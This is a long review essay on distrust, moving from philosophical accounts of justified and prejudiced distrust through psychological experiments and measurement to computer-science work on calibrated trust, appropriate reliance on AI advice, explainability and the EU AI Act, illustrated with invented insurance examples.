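Krishnamurthy regards distrust like King's as a further check on power. James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution, did not expect good motives to prevent tyranny. He relied partly on the size of the republic, which he thought would contain many factions with conflicting aims. He did not foresee a white majority that would stay united against a Black minority. The distrust that he and others built into the Constitution therefore did little for Black citizens, who had to act on their own. Krishnamurthy admits that the benefit of distrust depends on circumstances, and that distrust can encourage extremism or violence where people are also frustrated and cynical.

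Matthes (2015), in *On the Democratic Value of Distrust*, accepts that distrust can be politically useful but doubts that it can be if it is only a belief. People cannot simply decide what to believe, and someone who is confident that an institution is unjust may keep relying on it and become apathetic. He prefers Hawley's account because it treats distrust as partly an action, refusing to rely on others. He would add resentment, which could help explain why people act.

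His point about apathy is a good one, but King's supporters could only partly refuse. They could stay out of the shops but could not do without the courts or choose another police force. For people in that position, the active part of distrust has to be something other than non-reliance, such as protesting or recording what officials do.

Matthes also argues that distrust is part of democracy itself, not merely a means of protecting it. He notes that helping to bring about political change doesn't make something a democratic value, since police brutality in Birmingham did that too. In his view, citizens who refuse to assume that their representatives will keep their commitments show "a healthy distrust" and are taking part in self-government, whether or not they prevent any abuse in a particular case.

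Hardin (2002), in *Liberal distrust*, writes that political and economic liberalism both began in distrust. Economic liberals objected to states that gave some people advantages by restricting others' opportunities, and the American constitution grew out of that hostility. As D'Cruz summarises the argument, officials have incentives to arrange benefits for themselves, so the people whose interests they might sacrifice have good reason to distrust them. Unlike King's reason for distrust, Hardin's does not depend on a broken promise, so it can apply before any official has abused their office.

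### Good grounds for distrust

Govier's list of good grounds for distrust, which D'Cruz quotes from her 1992 paper, is mostly about conduct and character. She writes that distrust is warranted when people lie or deliberately deceive us, break promises, are hypocritical or insincere, try to manipulate us, are corrupt or dishonest, or cannot be counted on to follow moral norms. It is also warranted when they are incompetent, have no concern for us or deliberately seek to harm us.

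D'Cruz expects the feelings that accompany distrust to vary with its grounds: resentment where we suspect ill will, something closer to wariness or irritation where we doubt a person's competence, and a touch of disgust where we doubt their integrity. The difference also affects what the distrusted person can do to regain trust. A surgeon who is out of practice can train, and most patients will then think better of her, but training won't help if they think she lied to them.

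Govier's list does not include incentives, so it does not clearly cover an insurer that would gain from overcharging but has never done so. Hardin's reasoning covers this case because it rests on the company's position. His reasoning supports demanding checks on the insurer, as liberals demanded checks on governments, but it is not enough to justify calling the insurer dishonest.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think the social and political climate also affects how far people should trust one another before they look at evidence about individuals. Where one group oppresses another, the two are often untrustworthy toward each other, so members of the oppressed group may be right to start out cautious. *Skepticism* (2023), an article on preemptive distrust, adds that distrust can be both necessary and a burden on the people who bear it.

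### How distrust goes wrong

Govier observes that people who distrust someone interpret even that person's good behaviour as misleading. Victoria McGeer similarly thinks that both trust and distrust shape how we understand events and so reinforce themselves.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any error in logic. You think there is an even chance that a shopkeeper is dishonest, and you assume that a dishonest one would cheat you on half of your visits. After four honest transactions, the chance that he is dishonest falls from 50 to about 6 per cent. But if you assume that a dishonest shopkeeper would behave perfectly at first to win you over, the same four visits are no evidence of his honesty, and the chance stays at 50 per cent.

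That second assumption is not always foolish. King made a similar one when he read Connor's restraint as a tactic. He had reasons besides his distrust, since Connor openly defended segregation and the police chief of Albany, Georgia, had already used restraint to defeat demonstrators there. King was proved right in early May, when hundreds of children joined the marches and Connor's men used high-pressure hoses and dogs. Such an assumption becomes dangerous when its only support is the distrust it protects. Govier warns that extreme distrust can end in an almost paranoid view of the world.

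Karen Jones, who treats distrust as an emotional attitude, describes two further distortions. Distrust can be *recalcitrant*, meaning that we are still anxious about relying on someone we sincerely believe is trustworthy. It can also *spill over* from its original target to others nearby. D'Cruz gives the example of politicians and others who use a dramatic but unrepresentative case to stir up distrust of all refugees.

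Prejudice makes these distortions worse. In October 2016 a passenger lost consciousness on a Delta flight, and a Black physician, Dr Cross, offered to help. As D'Cruz retells Cross's account, a flight attendant called her "sweetie" and told her that the crew were looking for actual physicians, which insulted Cross and delayed the passenger's care. Jones writes of the young Black men whom American police frequently stop that "by doing nothing at all they are taken to be signaling untrustworthiness".

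The philosopher Laurence Thomas described being distrusted in *Ebony* magazine in 1990. At times he had looked over his shoulder for the danger that a white person was reacting to, and then realised that the person saw him as the danger. He wrote that Black men rarely enjoy "the public trust". People have this trust when strangers regard them as morally decent in a variety of situations, however they dress or behave.

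His case shows that the reasoning behind the second opinion leaves out the harm to the person who is distrusted. A pedestrian who crosses the road to avoid a stranger loses a few seconds, so even a minute chance of danger might seem to justify crossing if only the pedestrian's interests counted. But the stranger may meet the same reaction many times a day. The patient's second opinion does her surgeon very little harm, and doctors expect patients to ask for one.

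Thomas also thought that such distrust damages the character of the people it falls on, because living morally without moral and social affirmation is very nearly psychologically impossible. That seems too strong, since many people act well under lifelong suspicion. D'Cruz argues more cautiously that a man who can do nothing to prove himself has less incentive to try, fewer occasions to show himself that he is trustworthy, and no encouragement from other people's hope.

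There is often no good way to answer wrongful distrust. A shopper who zips up her bag and keeps her hands visible may seem to be putting on an act, because confidence tricksters also work hard at seeming honest. If she confronts the assistant who has been following her, he can easily deny it and may believe his own denial. D'Cruz worries that responding with patience would stifle her justified indignation and damage her self-respect. He thinks she may sometimes do best to behave as if the staff trusted her, though he concedes that this takes great patience and may feel false.

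### Humble trust

Gandhi thought people should try to give up distrust, and wrote that brave people disdain it. D'Cruz objects that nobody has a right to be brave on behalf of others whose position is more precarious. For example, a manager who refuses to distrust a violent employee may leave the night staff to face the consequences.

H. J. N. Horsburgh made a milder proposal in 1960, that we rely on people in order to help them become trustworthy. Pamela Hieronymi replies that the result depends on whether those people think the doubts about them are reasonable. A former thief may be moved when someone hands him the keys, but a person who has never stolen anything may find it high-handed or insulting to learn that her colleagues are relying on her to improve her character.

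D'Cruz proposes what he calls humble trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a humble scepticism towards one's own distrust where that distrust matches oppressive stereotypes, together with an effort to correct their influence. A person can practise it while still afraid. D'Cruz argues that people cannot stop feeling suspicious at will, but they can still entrust someone with something they value, which gives that person a chance to respond well. If the person does, the experience may in time weaken the suspicion.

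Humble trust would have been sensible for the flight attendant, who could have let Cross begin to help and asked about her training as she worked. It would have been poor advice for the Black citizens of Birmingham. They had already halted their demonstrations because of the merchants' promise and then saw the segregation signs go back up, and their distrust didn't reflect a stereotype that oppressed white merchants. The case for humble trust is strongest for people who can bear being wrong and whose distrust does the most harm to others. A vulnerable person facing a powerful one will often meet neither condition.

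### Tests for a justified distrust

Two cases show what these accounts together require. Black customers in Birmingham distrust merchants who promised to remove the segregation signs from their shops, and a store detective distrusts a Black customer and follows her around.

Hawley would ask what each party has a commitment to do. The merchants had made a promise, and the customer has an unspoken commitment not to steal, so the detective's attitude passes this test too. Matthes hoped that the test would help to exclude racist distrust. It cannot exclude the detective's attitude, but it does exclude some other cases. For example, white citizens cannot appropriately distrust other white citizens for failing to favour their own race, because nobody has a commitment to do that.

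The detective who follows only Black customers lacks evidence for his distrust. Govier's grounds concern what people have done or what they are like, and the customer has only walked in, whereas the merchants had broken their word. Hardin would allow a reason based on someone's position, but that reason applies to everybody in the same position. A store that checks every bag at the door may be acting on such a reason, but the detective is not, because he singles out some customers by race.

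Distrust should also extend no further than the reasons for it. King's distrust of white moderates as a group differs from the spillover that Jones describes, even though most of them had never promised to take down a sign. King based it on their long record of inaction and predicted only what they would do without pressure. He also named people who had proved to be exceptions, whereas the detective makes no exceptions because he has not looked for any.

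Finally, a person who distrusts others should be able to say what would change her mind, and should consider how a mistake would harm them. The Birmingham activists could have said that the signs had to come down and stay down. When national pressure led to new negotiations in May, they took part. The customer has no such condition to meet, because the detective may see an open bag as an opportunity to steal and a closed one as a hiding place. If he is wrong about her, she is insulted, and he can follow someone else.

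## 1998 to 2025: psychologists separate distrust from low trust

Philosophers mostly argued about distrust using invented cases. Psychologists wanted to measure it and learn how it affects people's thinking, so they first had to decide whether distrust is just very low trust.

### One scale or two

Suppose three customers rate the same insurer on a scale from 1 (complete distrust) to 7 (complete trust), and all choose 4. Anna knows nothing about the company. Beth has heard that it overcharges people and is looking for evidence. Carla is sure it will pay her claims and equally sure it will raise her premium whenever it can.

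In the oldest model, trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, so all three customers have the same attitude. Rotter's questionnaire used this model, and so did laboratory games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by exploiting the other. Researchers counted cooperative moves as trust and competitive moves as distrust. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) points out that a player may also stop cooperating out of boredom or by mistake.

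The best-known definition of trust comes from a 1995 paper on organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. They define it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Peters and Visser write in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) that much research on trust in automation and AI builds on this model.

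A second model keeps the single scale but treats its middle as a separate state, suspicion, in which people hold back and look for information about the other party's intentions. In *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, Peters (2025) says AI research should consider this model too. The model describes Beth well, but it doesn't fit Anna, who isn't looking for anything, or Carla, who has already made up her mind.

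We need two scales to describe Carla, one for trust and one for distrust. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies proposed them for relationships at work in *Trust and Distrust: New Relationships and Realities* (1998). They define trust as confident positive expectations about another person's conduct, and distrust as "confident negative expectations regarding another's conduct". Conduct here covers what people say, what they do and how they make decisions. A person with low trust lacks hope and hesitates, while a person with high distrust is afraid, sceptical and watchful, suspects sinister intentions and wants protection from what the other person may do.

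Trust and distrust can be correlated even when they are measured on separate scales. Peters notes that high trust usually goes with low distrust on this model too. Similarly, tall people tend to be heavier, but height and weight are still separate measurements.

### Four combinations of trust and distrust

Low trust with low distrust is typical of new or shallow relationships, in which people know too little to expect anything in particular. Anna's attitude to her insurer is an example.

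To illustrate high trust with low distrust, Lewicki, McAllister and Bies borrowed the example of a farmer who leaves vegetables on an unattended stand and relies on passers-by to pay. The example is odd because the farmer also locks the cash box, bolts it to the stand and puts out only a few vegetables at a time. The farmer seems to trust people to pay but distrust them with the money in the box. Two old friends who lend each other money without a written agreement would be a better example.

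People with low trust and high distrust avoid depending on the other party. If they can't avoid it, they put a lot of resources into controls and keep their dealings narrow. For example, if the only fishmonger in town has made several short deliveries, a restaurant might weigh every crate and never pay in advance.

A single scale cannot represent the fourth combination, high trust with high distrust. Lewicki and colleagues illustrate it with a 1993 field study of Italian political journalists, who had to build trusting relationships with politicians to get any information from them, but distrusted them enough to check what they said before publishing it.

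D'Cruz could accept this and still hold that nobody can trust and distrust the same person on the same matter, because Lewicki and colleagues describe trust and distrust on different matters. They think the right answer to "do you trust him?" is "to do what?" In their example, one spouse trusts the other to look after the children but not to drive the sports car, having seen how little experience the other has with a manual gearbox. Carla also trusts and distrusts her insurer on different matters.

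The two views could conflict only when trust and distrust concern the same matter, and there the philosophers are right if we take the 1998 definitions literally. Carla cannot be confident both that her next bill will be fair and that it will be unfair. But a patient can feel great hope and great fear about the same operation. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies count hope as a mark of trust and fear as a mark of distrust, so she may well report both on a questionnaire about feelings. Whether she both trusts and distrusts her surgeon depends on whether such feelings are enough for trust and distrust, which the philosophers also dispute.

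However, if we may divide matters as finely as we like, no case could count against D'Cruz's rule. Someone could say that the journalists trust a politician to tell them something interesting and distrust him to tell them something accurate, and that these are two separate matters.

### Experiments on the benefits of distrust

Psychologists became more interested in distrust when experiments suggested that it can help people think. *Encoding under Trust and Distrust* (Schul, Mayo and Burnstein, 2004) reports three experiments that paired a word with a signal of trust or distrust, then tested which other words came to mind more easily. The word "dark" made it easier to think of "night" after a signal of trust, and of "light" after a signal of distrust. This happened even though the signal had no meaningful connection with the word and people could not prepare a strategy. The researchers concluded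 that distrust automatically leads people to consider that what they are told might be false.

The same three psychologists then asked whether this openness to alternatives extends beyond words. Their 2008 paper, *The value of distrust*, gives the example of someone buying a shiny red car. A buyer who trusts the seller will assume that a car that looks good also runs well, while a distrustful buyer may wonder whether the paint hides a fault. The psychologists expected trusting people to do better when things are as they seem, and distrustful people to do better when the usual assumptions fail.

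In the first experiment, participants did a preliminary task designed to put them in a trusting or distrustful state. They then repeatedly predicted an outcome from two scores, such as a job applicant's performance from motivation and education, and learned after each prediction whether it was right. For some participants, both scores raised the outcome, as most people expect. For others, one score raised it and the other lowered it. With simple addition and subtraction, an applicant with 8 points for motivation and 6 for education would get 14 under the first rule and 2 under the second. A second experiment used outcomes that depended on the higher or the lower of the two scores.

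In the third experiment, participants formed an impression of a trustworthy or untrustworthy face and kept it in mind while they solved arithmetic puzzles made of matchsticks. Across the experiments, distrust made people more sensitive to rules they would not normally expect.

Mayer and Mussweiler reported in 2011 that distrust can also make people more creative. According to Paaßen and colleagues' summary of the results, it did so by making people's thinking more flexible. Mayo reviews this research in *Cognition is a matter of trust* and argues that an unreliable source, an unrelated cue or a person's own personality can lead to a "distrust mindset".

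Independent laboratories do not seem to have published direct replications of these experiments, which would be useful because one of the methods behind the creativity finding now looks unreliable. In one of their studies, Mayer and Mussweiler influenced participants by having them put jumbled words into sentences. Psychologists had long used this technique to put people in a hostile frame of mind, and the *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (2018) tested that use in many laboratories. People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences were expected to judge ambiguous behaviour as more hostile than people who had seen few such sentences. They judged it as 0.08 points less hostile, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.18 points less to 0.01 points more. Because the report tested hostility, it does not refute the finding on creativity, and it has little bearing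 on the experiment with faces.

Even if all the results hold up, they do not show that justified distrust helps people. A suspicious-looking face gave participants no reason to distrust a matchstick puzzle. Their distrust helped because the puzzle happened to require an unusual solution.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to AI. Schul, Mayo and Burnstein distinguish distrust from ordinary uncertainty by comparing a slot machine with a deceiver. Both can cost us money, but only the deceiver knows what we expect and can fake normal behaviour. Paaßen and colleagues doubt that mental habits suited to detecting human dishonesty play a major part when people deal with AI. That seems right for someone checking whether software has identified a mushroom correctly. But a customer who wonders why her insurer bought a scoring system is thinking about people's motives, so those habits may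 still be useful.

### The costs of distrust

In 2024, Mayo called the distrust mindset a "double-edged sword". Distrust counters people's tendency to believe what they are told. But according to Paaßen and colleagues' summary of her argument, it also makes people reject correct information.

Which effect matters more depends on how much false information people see. Suppose a trusting reader believes everything, while a distrustful reader rejects 80 per cent of false messages but also 20 per cent of true ones. If 10 out of 100 messages are false, the trusting reader makes 10 mistakes and the distrustful reader makes 20 (2 false messages believed and 18 true ones rejected). If 50 are false, the trusting reader makes 50 mistakes and the distrustful reader still makes 20.

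Distrust can make people worse at telling liars from honest people when they look for the wrong signs of lying. In two experiments reported in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, participants whose distrust had been aroused judged people who told the truth to be more deceitful than liars. The difference was large in the first experiment, which had 93 participants (Cohen's d = 0.89, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large). The second found an even larger difference (d = 2.09), but it had only 54 participants, so that figure is hard to take at face value. Distrustful participants in the second experiment also relied more on false signs of lying when they judged honest people, which is some evidence that these signs misled them.

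Distrust can also keep people from finding out that they are wrong, because someone who watches a person constantly never learns what that person would do unwatched. Lewicki and colleagues describe a 1958 study by Strickland in which managers who monitored their subordinates closely came to distrust them more than other managers did, though the subordinates were equally trustworthy.

More alternatives do not always make a decision easier either. In three studies, *Distrusting your moral compass* tested how distrust affects dilemmas in which harming someone would produce the best overall outcome. Distrust strengthened both people's inclination to avoid harm and their inclination to choose the best outcome. These effects cancelled out in the usual measure of people's judgments, so distrust appeared to make no difference on that measure.

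Mayo proposes pausing as an alternative to both trust and distrust. She argues that people can understand a statement without immediately labelling it true or false, and calls this model Cartesian, after Descartes's method of doubt. Many psychologists assume instead that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it and need further effort to reject it. In Mayo's view, people should make accuracy their priority and delay their verdict, but they need not think harder. Some experiments with misinformation suggest that reminding people about accuracy helps.

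Mayo acknowledges that this depends on what people already know. An insurance customer could think for a week about the claim that she has a 20 per cent risk of a certain illness, but without medical knowledge or data about similar people she would be no closer to knowing whether it is true. She also needs to decide whether the company should use the figure at all, even if it is accurate. Paaßen and colleagues add that a mindset belongs to an individual, while the distrust they mean also involves taking a critical position in society.

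General distrust is harder to defend. In 2023, Thielmann and Hilbig studied distrust as a lasting personality trait, the belief that other people are untrustworthy, exploitative and selfish at one's expense. They argue that this trait helps cause populist beliefs and a readiness to believe in conspiracies. The influence could also run the other way, since people who come to believe in a large conspiracy will distrust more people.

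Unlike King's distrust of white moderates, general distrust has no particular target. Someone with strong general distrust would suspect an honest insurer almost as readily as a dishonest one, so we learn little about the insurer from her suspicion. But a high score on a trait questionnaire does not prove that she is unreasonable, because she may have lived among people who exploited her.

### Measuring distrust of machines

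Researchers usually measure people's distrust of a machine by asking them about it. In 2000, Jian and colleagues published a widely used questionnaire in which people rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Seven statements express trust, for example that the system is reliable, and five express distrust, for example that it is deceptive. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites, so a researcher can reverse the ratings of the five distrust statements and average all twelve into a single trust score.

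Very different answers can produce similar averages. Someone who agrees completely with all twelve statements gets 4.5, someone who rejects all twelve gets 3.5, and someone who picks the middle option every time gets 4. The first person may have strong, mixed views about the system, yet scores only half a point higher than the last, who may have no view at all.

Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to rise and fall together, can test whether the twelve statements measure one attitude or two. If one attitude lay behind all of them, people who agreed more with the trust statements would reliably agree less with the distrust statements. Peters cites two such analyses, one by Spain and colleagues in 2008 and one about AI by Scharowski and colleagues in 2025, and both favoured two factors. Lewicki and colleagues mention earlier questionnaire studies of relationships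 at work that also found distrust to be distinct from trust. In 2007, however, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis still saw no credible evidence that distrust is a separate concept.

They had some reason for doubt, because the wording of a questionnaire can produce two factors by itself. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Suppose there is only one attitude, t, and each person also has an unrelated tendency to agree, a. Answers to the trust statements then reflect t + a, and answers to the distrust statements reflect −t + a. Without the tendency to agree, the two sets of answers would have a correlation of −1. If the variance of a is a third of the variance of t, the correlation is only −0.5. A factor analysis could then find two factors even though there is only one attitude. People who overlook that some statements are negative would weaken the correlation in a similar way.

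To test for this, researchers could word some trust statements negatively ("I would not depend on this system") and some distrust statements so that people express distrust by disagreeing ("I see no need to check this system"). If answers then grouped by wording, the second factor would be an artefact. Researchers could also measure behaviour. Lewicki and colleagues list checking, monitoring and withholding information as typical of distrust. If, among people with equal trust scores, those with higher distrust scores checked a system's output more often, a habit of agreeing would be a poor explanation for their scores. Without such tests, finding two factors is fairly weak evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. The case of Anna and Carla is a better reason to ask about both, and it does not depend on factor analysis.

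Jian and colleagues' trust statements are largely about whether a system works dependably, while their distrust statements include deception and harmful consequences. A customer at high risk of illness could agree that her insurer's score is reliable and that it will harm her. Her answers would support two factors, but those factors might be the system's competence and the purpose of its use rather than trust and distrust.

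Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, avoid this mixture of subjects by asking only how much people trust the AI's advice and, separately, how much they distrust it. They suggest that someone who scores high on both may be using the system while double-checking some of its output. But the questions are so short that people have to decide for themselves what "distrust" means, and a researcher cannot tell whether they doubt the advice or the company behind it. Peters and Scharlau also cite a review which found that only 14 per cent of studies on appropriate trust in AI consider distrust.

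## 2004 to 2024: computer scientists aim at calibrated trust and trustworthy AI

Psychologists studied distrust of machines mainly through questionnaires, while engineers took up the subject because of accidents in which people had trusted a machine too much or too little. The engineers wanted people's trust to match what a machine can do, and at first they treated distrust only as a failure to achieve that match.

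### Misuse, disuse and calibration

When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses such cases to illustrate two terms from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley: *misuse*, which is relying on automation when one should not, and *disuse*, which is rejecting automation that would have done the job.

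Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, because an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. If a car's lane-keeping system works 90 per cent of the time, a driver who expects 99 per cent overtrusts it, and one who expects 70 per cent distrusts it. Lee and See say trust has poor *resolution* when it changes very little even though the machine's capability changes a lot. For example, heavy rain might cut the system's reliability from 90 to 50 per cent while the driver's trust hardly changes.

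By this definition, distrust is always a mistake and can never be justified. A driver who knows that the system fails half the time in heavy rain, and therefore refuses to let it steer, counts as well calibrated and does not distrust it.

This way of speaking does little harm on a ship's bridge, where the crew, the passengers and the owner all want the ship to stay off the rocks and mainly need to know how well the navigation system works. Lee and See's definition of trust mentions a person's goals, and they list a machine's purpose alongside its performance, but they measure calibration against capability. An insurance customer who knows exactly how accurate her health score is could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still object to the score's purpose.

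### Following advice only when it is right

As computers began to give advice, researchers adopted *appropriate reliance* as an aim. People rely on a system appropriately if they follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

Many experiments count these outcomes. In an invented example, a system gives a participant 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. She follows 76 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, so she under-relies 4 times and over-relies 8 times. Her reliance is appropriate in the other 88 cases, which is her score. If she had followed all the advice, she would have scored 80. To score 100, she would have to know which advice was wrong, so the measure depends on her knowledge of the subject as well as her attitude to the system.

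Peters and Visser argue that raising people's trust in a system can lead them to reject less of its good advice, but can't prevent them from following its bad advice. To avoid that, people need to recognise reasons not to rely on the system. Peters and Visser therefore want designers to encourage some distrust alongside trust, which is possible if the two are separate attitudes.

Designers have tried many ways to improve how people rely on AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that display how confident they are, make users wait before seeing the advice, or warn users who spend too little time reading an explanation. In one driving simulator, a lemon scent signalled to drivers that the automated car had become less reliable, and a lavender scent signalled that it had become more reliable.

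The results were mixed. The smells seemed to help drivers adjust their trust. In another experiment, making people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it reduced over-reliance, but people working with the AI still did worse than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. This would have looked like a success in an experiment that measured only how often people followed correct advice.

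The field has also been vague about its goal. Mehrotra and colleagues tried to obtain several hundred papers in full and found that 312 of them (75.3 per cent) defined neither appropriate trust nor any related concept. They excluded these papers, and further checks left them with 65. Few of the 65 considered distrust, and 38 per cent defined appropriate trust, or a related idea, as a match between what a system can do and what people think it can do.

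Few of the experiments put participants in a position like the insurance customer's. Participants mostly risked points or a bonus, and only one study, in which they took apart vehicle batteries, involved a task that was risky in itself. Participants also usually received the advice themselves and could ignore it. Mehrotra and colleagues ask what happens to measures based on agreement when a system's targets differ from the person's goals. If an insurer's system correctly advised a clerk to refuse a sick applicant, the clerk would score well for following the advice, and the score would leave out the applicant's view of it.

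### Do explanations make people trust AI?

In about half of the papers Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, researchers tried to build appropriate trust by making systems more transparent, often through explanations. Computer scientists use "explainable AI" to mean any method that helps people understand a system's output, such as listing the facts that most affected a credit score.

Much of this work assumes that explaining a system is a suitable way to make people trust it. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) named this assumption the *explainability-trust hypothesis* in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*. They quote twelve papers that more or less state it outright, and several others that make the more cautious claim that explanations should produce an appropriate level of trust.

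The collected evidence does not support the general hypothesis that explanations increase trust. Explanations increased trust in some studies, made no difference in others, and reduced it in a few. Kizilcec and colleagues, for example, found that too much information eroded trust.

Kästner and colleagues suggest three reasons why an explanation might fail to increase trust. People may already trust the system completely, they may not understand the explanation, or the explanation may reveal a problem. In the last case, the explanation has worked even if trust falls. For example, a customer might trust her health score less after learning that it rose because she had seen a psychotherapist. Her reaction wouldn't show that the insurer should have explained the score differently.

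Whether lower trust counts as a failure depends on why someone wanted to raise it. Kästner and colleagues point out that a company may want people to use its product whether or not it deserves their trust, while society has an interest in people trusting reliable technology. They advise engineers to work on trustworthiness first, because engineers have more control over a system than over people's attitudes to it. A trustworthy system will also usually do less harm even if nobody trusts it, and trust based on good experience is likely to last longer.

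Some computer scientists call a system trustworthy to a person in a particular context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer detector might be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. An explanation could justify the oncologist in believing that the detector works properly, even if she remained suspicious.

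They deliberately leave "works properly" vague, though they say that a hiring system must be fair to work properly. The insurer could say that the health score works properly if it predicts illness accurately, and a customer could answer that it does not if it prices sick people out of cover. Explaining how the software calculates the score would not settle that disagreement.

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) still defend a link between explanations and trust. They start from the idea that trusting something involves not monitoring it. If an explanation justifies a doctor's belief that a medical system is trustworthy, it can give her a reason to check the system less. This makes sense for a doctor who would otherwise check every result, but the insurance customer never monitored her score, and a good explanation might give her a reason to start.

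### Warranted distrust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues gave distrust a more positive role. They argued that explanations should increase people's trust in a system that deserves it and their distrust of one that does not.

They draw on Hawley's work on commitments and hold that people always trust an AI system to do something in particular, such as predict correctly or avoid discriminating by race. They call this a *contract*. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfill it. People trust the system if they believe it can do so and accept being vulnerable to what it does. They distrust it if they believe it cannot and therefore refuse to be vulnerable.

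Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose doctors trust a diagnostic tool because it has an attractive screen. The tool may be accurate, since a company that can afford good designers can often afford good engineers. But the doctors' trust is unwarranted, because they would trust the tool just as much if it were inaccurate.

This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, secretly make the system better or worse, and measure it again. If doctors rate their trust at 6 out of 7 before the tool gets worse and 3 afterwards, much of their trust was warranted. If they still rate it at 6, their trust probably depends on something other than the tool's performance. The test works only if the doctors see enough results to notice the change, so an unchanged rating after a day would prove little.

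Distrust is warranted if people distrust a system because it cannot fulfil the contract. Jacovi and colleagues expect no system to be trustworthy in every relevant respect, and argue that warranted distrust lets people use imperfect ones. For example, a model that is right only half the time can still be useful if an explanation shows which people it is usually right about. A loan officer could then rely on it for those applicants and ignore it for the rest.

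This improves on treating distrust as a mistake. Jacovi and colleagues also note that the same system creates different risks for different people. With a credit score, the loan officer risks lending to someone who does not repay, while the applicant risks paying too much for a loan or being refused one she deserves. Like Luhmann, they speak of the applicant's trust only if she can choose whether to use the system.

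However, they deliberately leave the motives of the people behind a system out of their model. They treat trust based on a developer's incentives as trust between people, and consider their notion of warranted trust ill-defined for it. This makes the model hard to apply to the insurance customer. If the contract is that the score predicts illness accurately, and it does, her distrust is unwarranted. But the contract might instead be that nobody will use the score to overcharge her, which no property of the software can guarantee because the insurer sets the premium.

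### The same accuracy for two different people

Two people can agree on how accurate a system is and still disagree about whether to use it. In an invented example, an insurer uses a score to decide which claims to refuse as fraudulent. Everyone knows that the score is right 90 per cent of the time, for honest and dishonest customers alike. On average, the insurer gains €10 when the score is right and loses €50 when it is wrong, so it can expect to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = €4 per claim.

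An honest customer gains nothing when the score is right, because she only gets the money the insurer owed her anyway. When it is wrong, she spends time and money worth €50 on getting her claim paid. On average, she loses €5 per claim (0.9 × €0 − 0.1 × €50 = −€5). Although both parties are perfectly calibrated, the insurer has a reason to buy software that the customer has a reason not to want.

Greater accuracy helps both of them, though not equally:

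| Accuracy | Insurer, per honest claim | Honest customer, per claim | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −€2.00 | −€10.00 | −€12.00 |
| 90% | +€4.00 | −€5.00 | −€1.00 |
| 95% | +€7.00 | −€2.50 | +€4.50 |
| 99% | +€9.40 | −€0.50 | +€8.90 |

The insurer gains once the score is right more than about 83 per cent of the time, but the customer only breaks even if it is always right. At 90 per cent, the insurer's gain is too small to cover the customer's loss. At 95 per cent, the insurer could pay her €3 per claim and both would be better off. Whether she should welcome the more accurate score therefore depends on whether the insurer pays her the €3.

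The baseline for these figures is an insurer that pays every honest claim without trouble. If clerks used to refuse 20 per cent of honest claims by mistake, at the same cost to the customer, she was already losing €10 per claim, and a score that is right 90 per cent of the time saves her €5. She might also benefit if the software reduced fraud and the insurer passed on the savings as lower premiums. To judge whether to welcome the system, she therefore has to know not only how accurate it is but also who pays for its errors, who keeps its benefits and what the insurer would do without it.

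### Seven requirements and an acceptable risk

European policymakers did ask for more than accuracy. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines that set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In plain words, they ask that:

- people can oversee the system and still make their own decisions
- it works reliably and resists attacks
- it protects people's privacy and uses sound data
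- people can find out how it works and know that they are dealing with a machine
- it does not discriminate, and people with different needs can use it
- its developers consider its effects on society and the environment
- someone answers for what it does

Paaßen and colleagues object that such lists concentrate on how to design, train and use a system, while a person's distrust may be about whether to automate a decision at all. This is not entirely fair to the expert group, which asks developers to assess a system's impact on individuals and to ensure redress. The group also says that if no ethically acceptable trade-off between principles exists, the system should not be developed or used in that form. But an impact assessment of the fraud score would show a gain of €4 for the insurer and a loss of €5 for the honest customer, and someone would still have to decide whether that is good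 enough.

The Commission then had to turn these ideas into law. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) examines the Commission's 2021 proposal, focusing on AI in public institutions. The Commission wanted to reduce the risks of AI but also increase its use, and it believed that a lack of trust was keeping people from adopting it. Many researchers see distrust in the same way. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, describes distrust as a barrier to developing and applying AI.

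The proposal banned uses of AI with "unacceptable" risks and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". Laux and colleagues argue that the Commission confused whether a system deserves people's trust with whether experts find its risks acceptable. Under the proposal, developers would make most of these judgments, although they profit from selling the system. The people a system makes decisions about had no defined role. In the invented example, the insurer and the customer have reason to judge the same error rate differently, so it matters whose judgment the law relies on.

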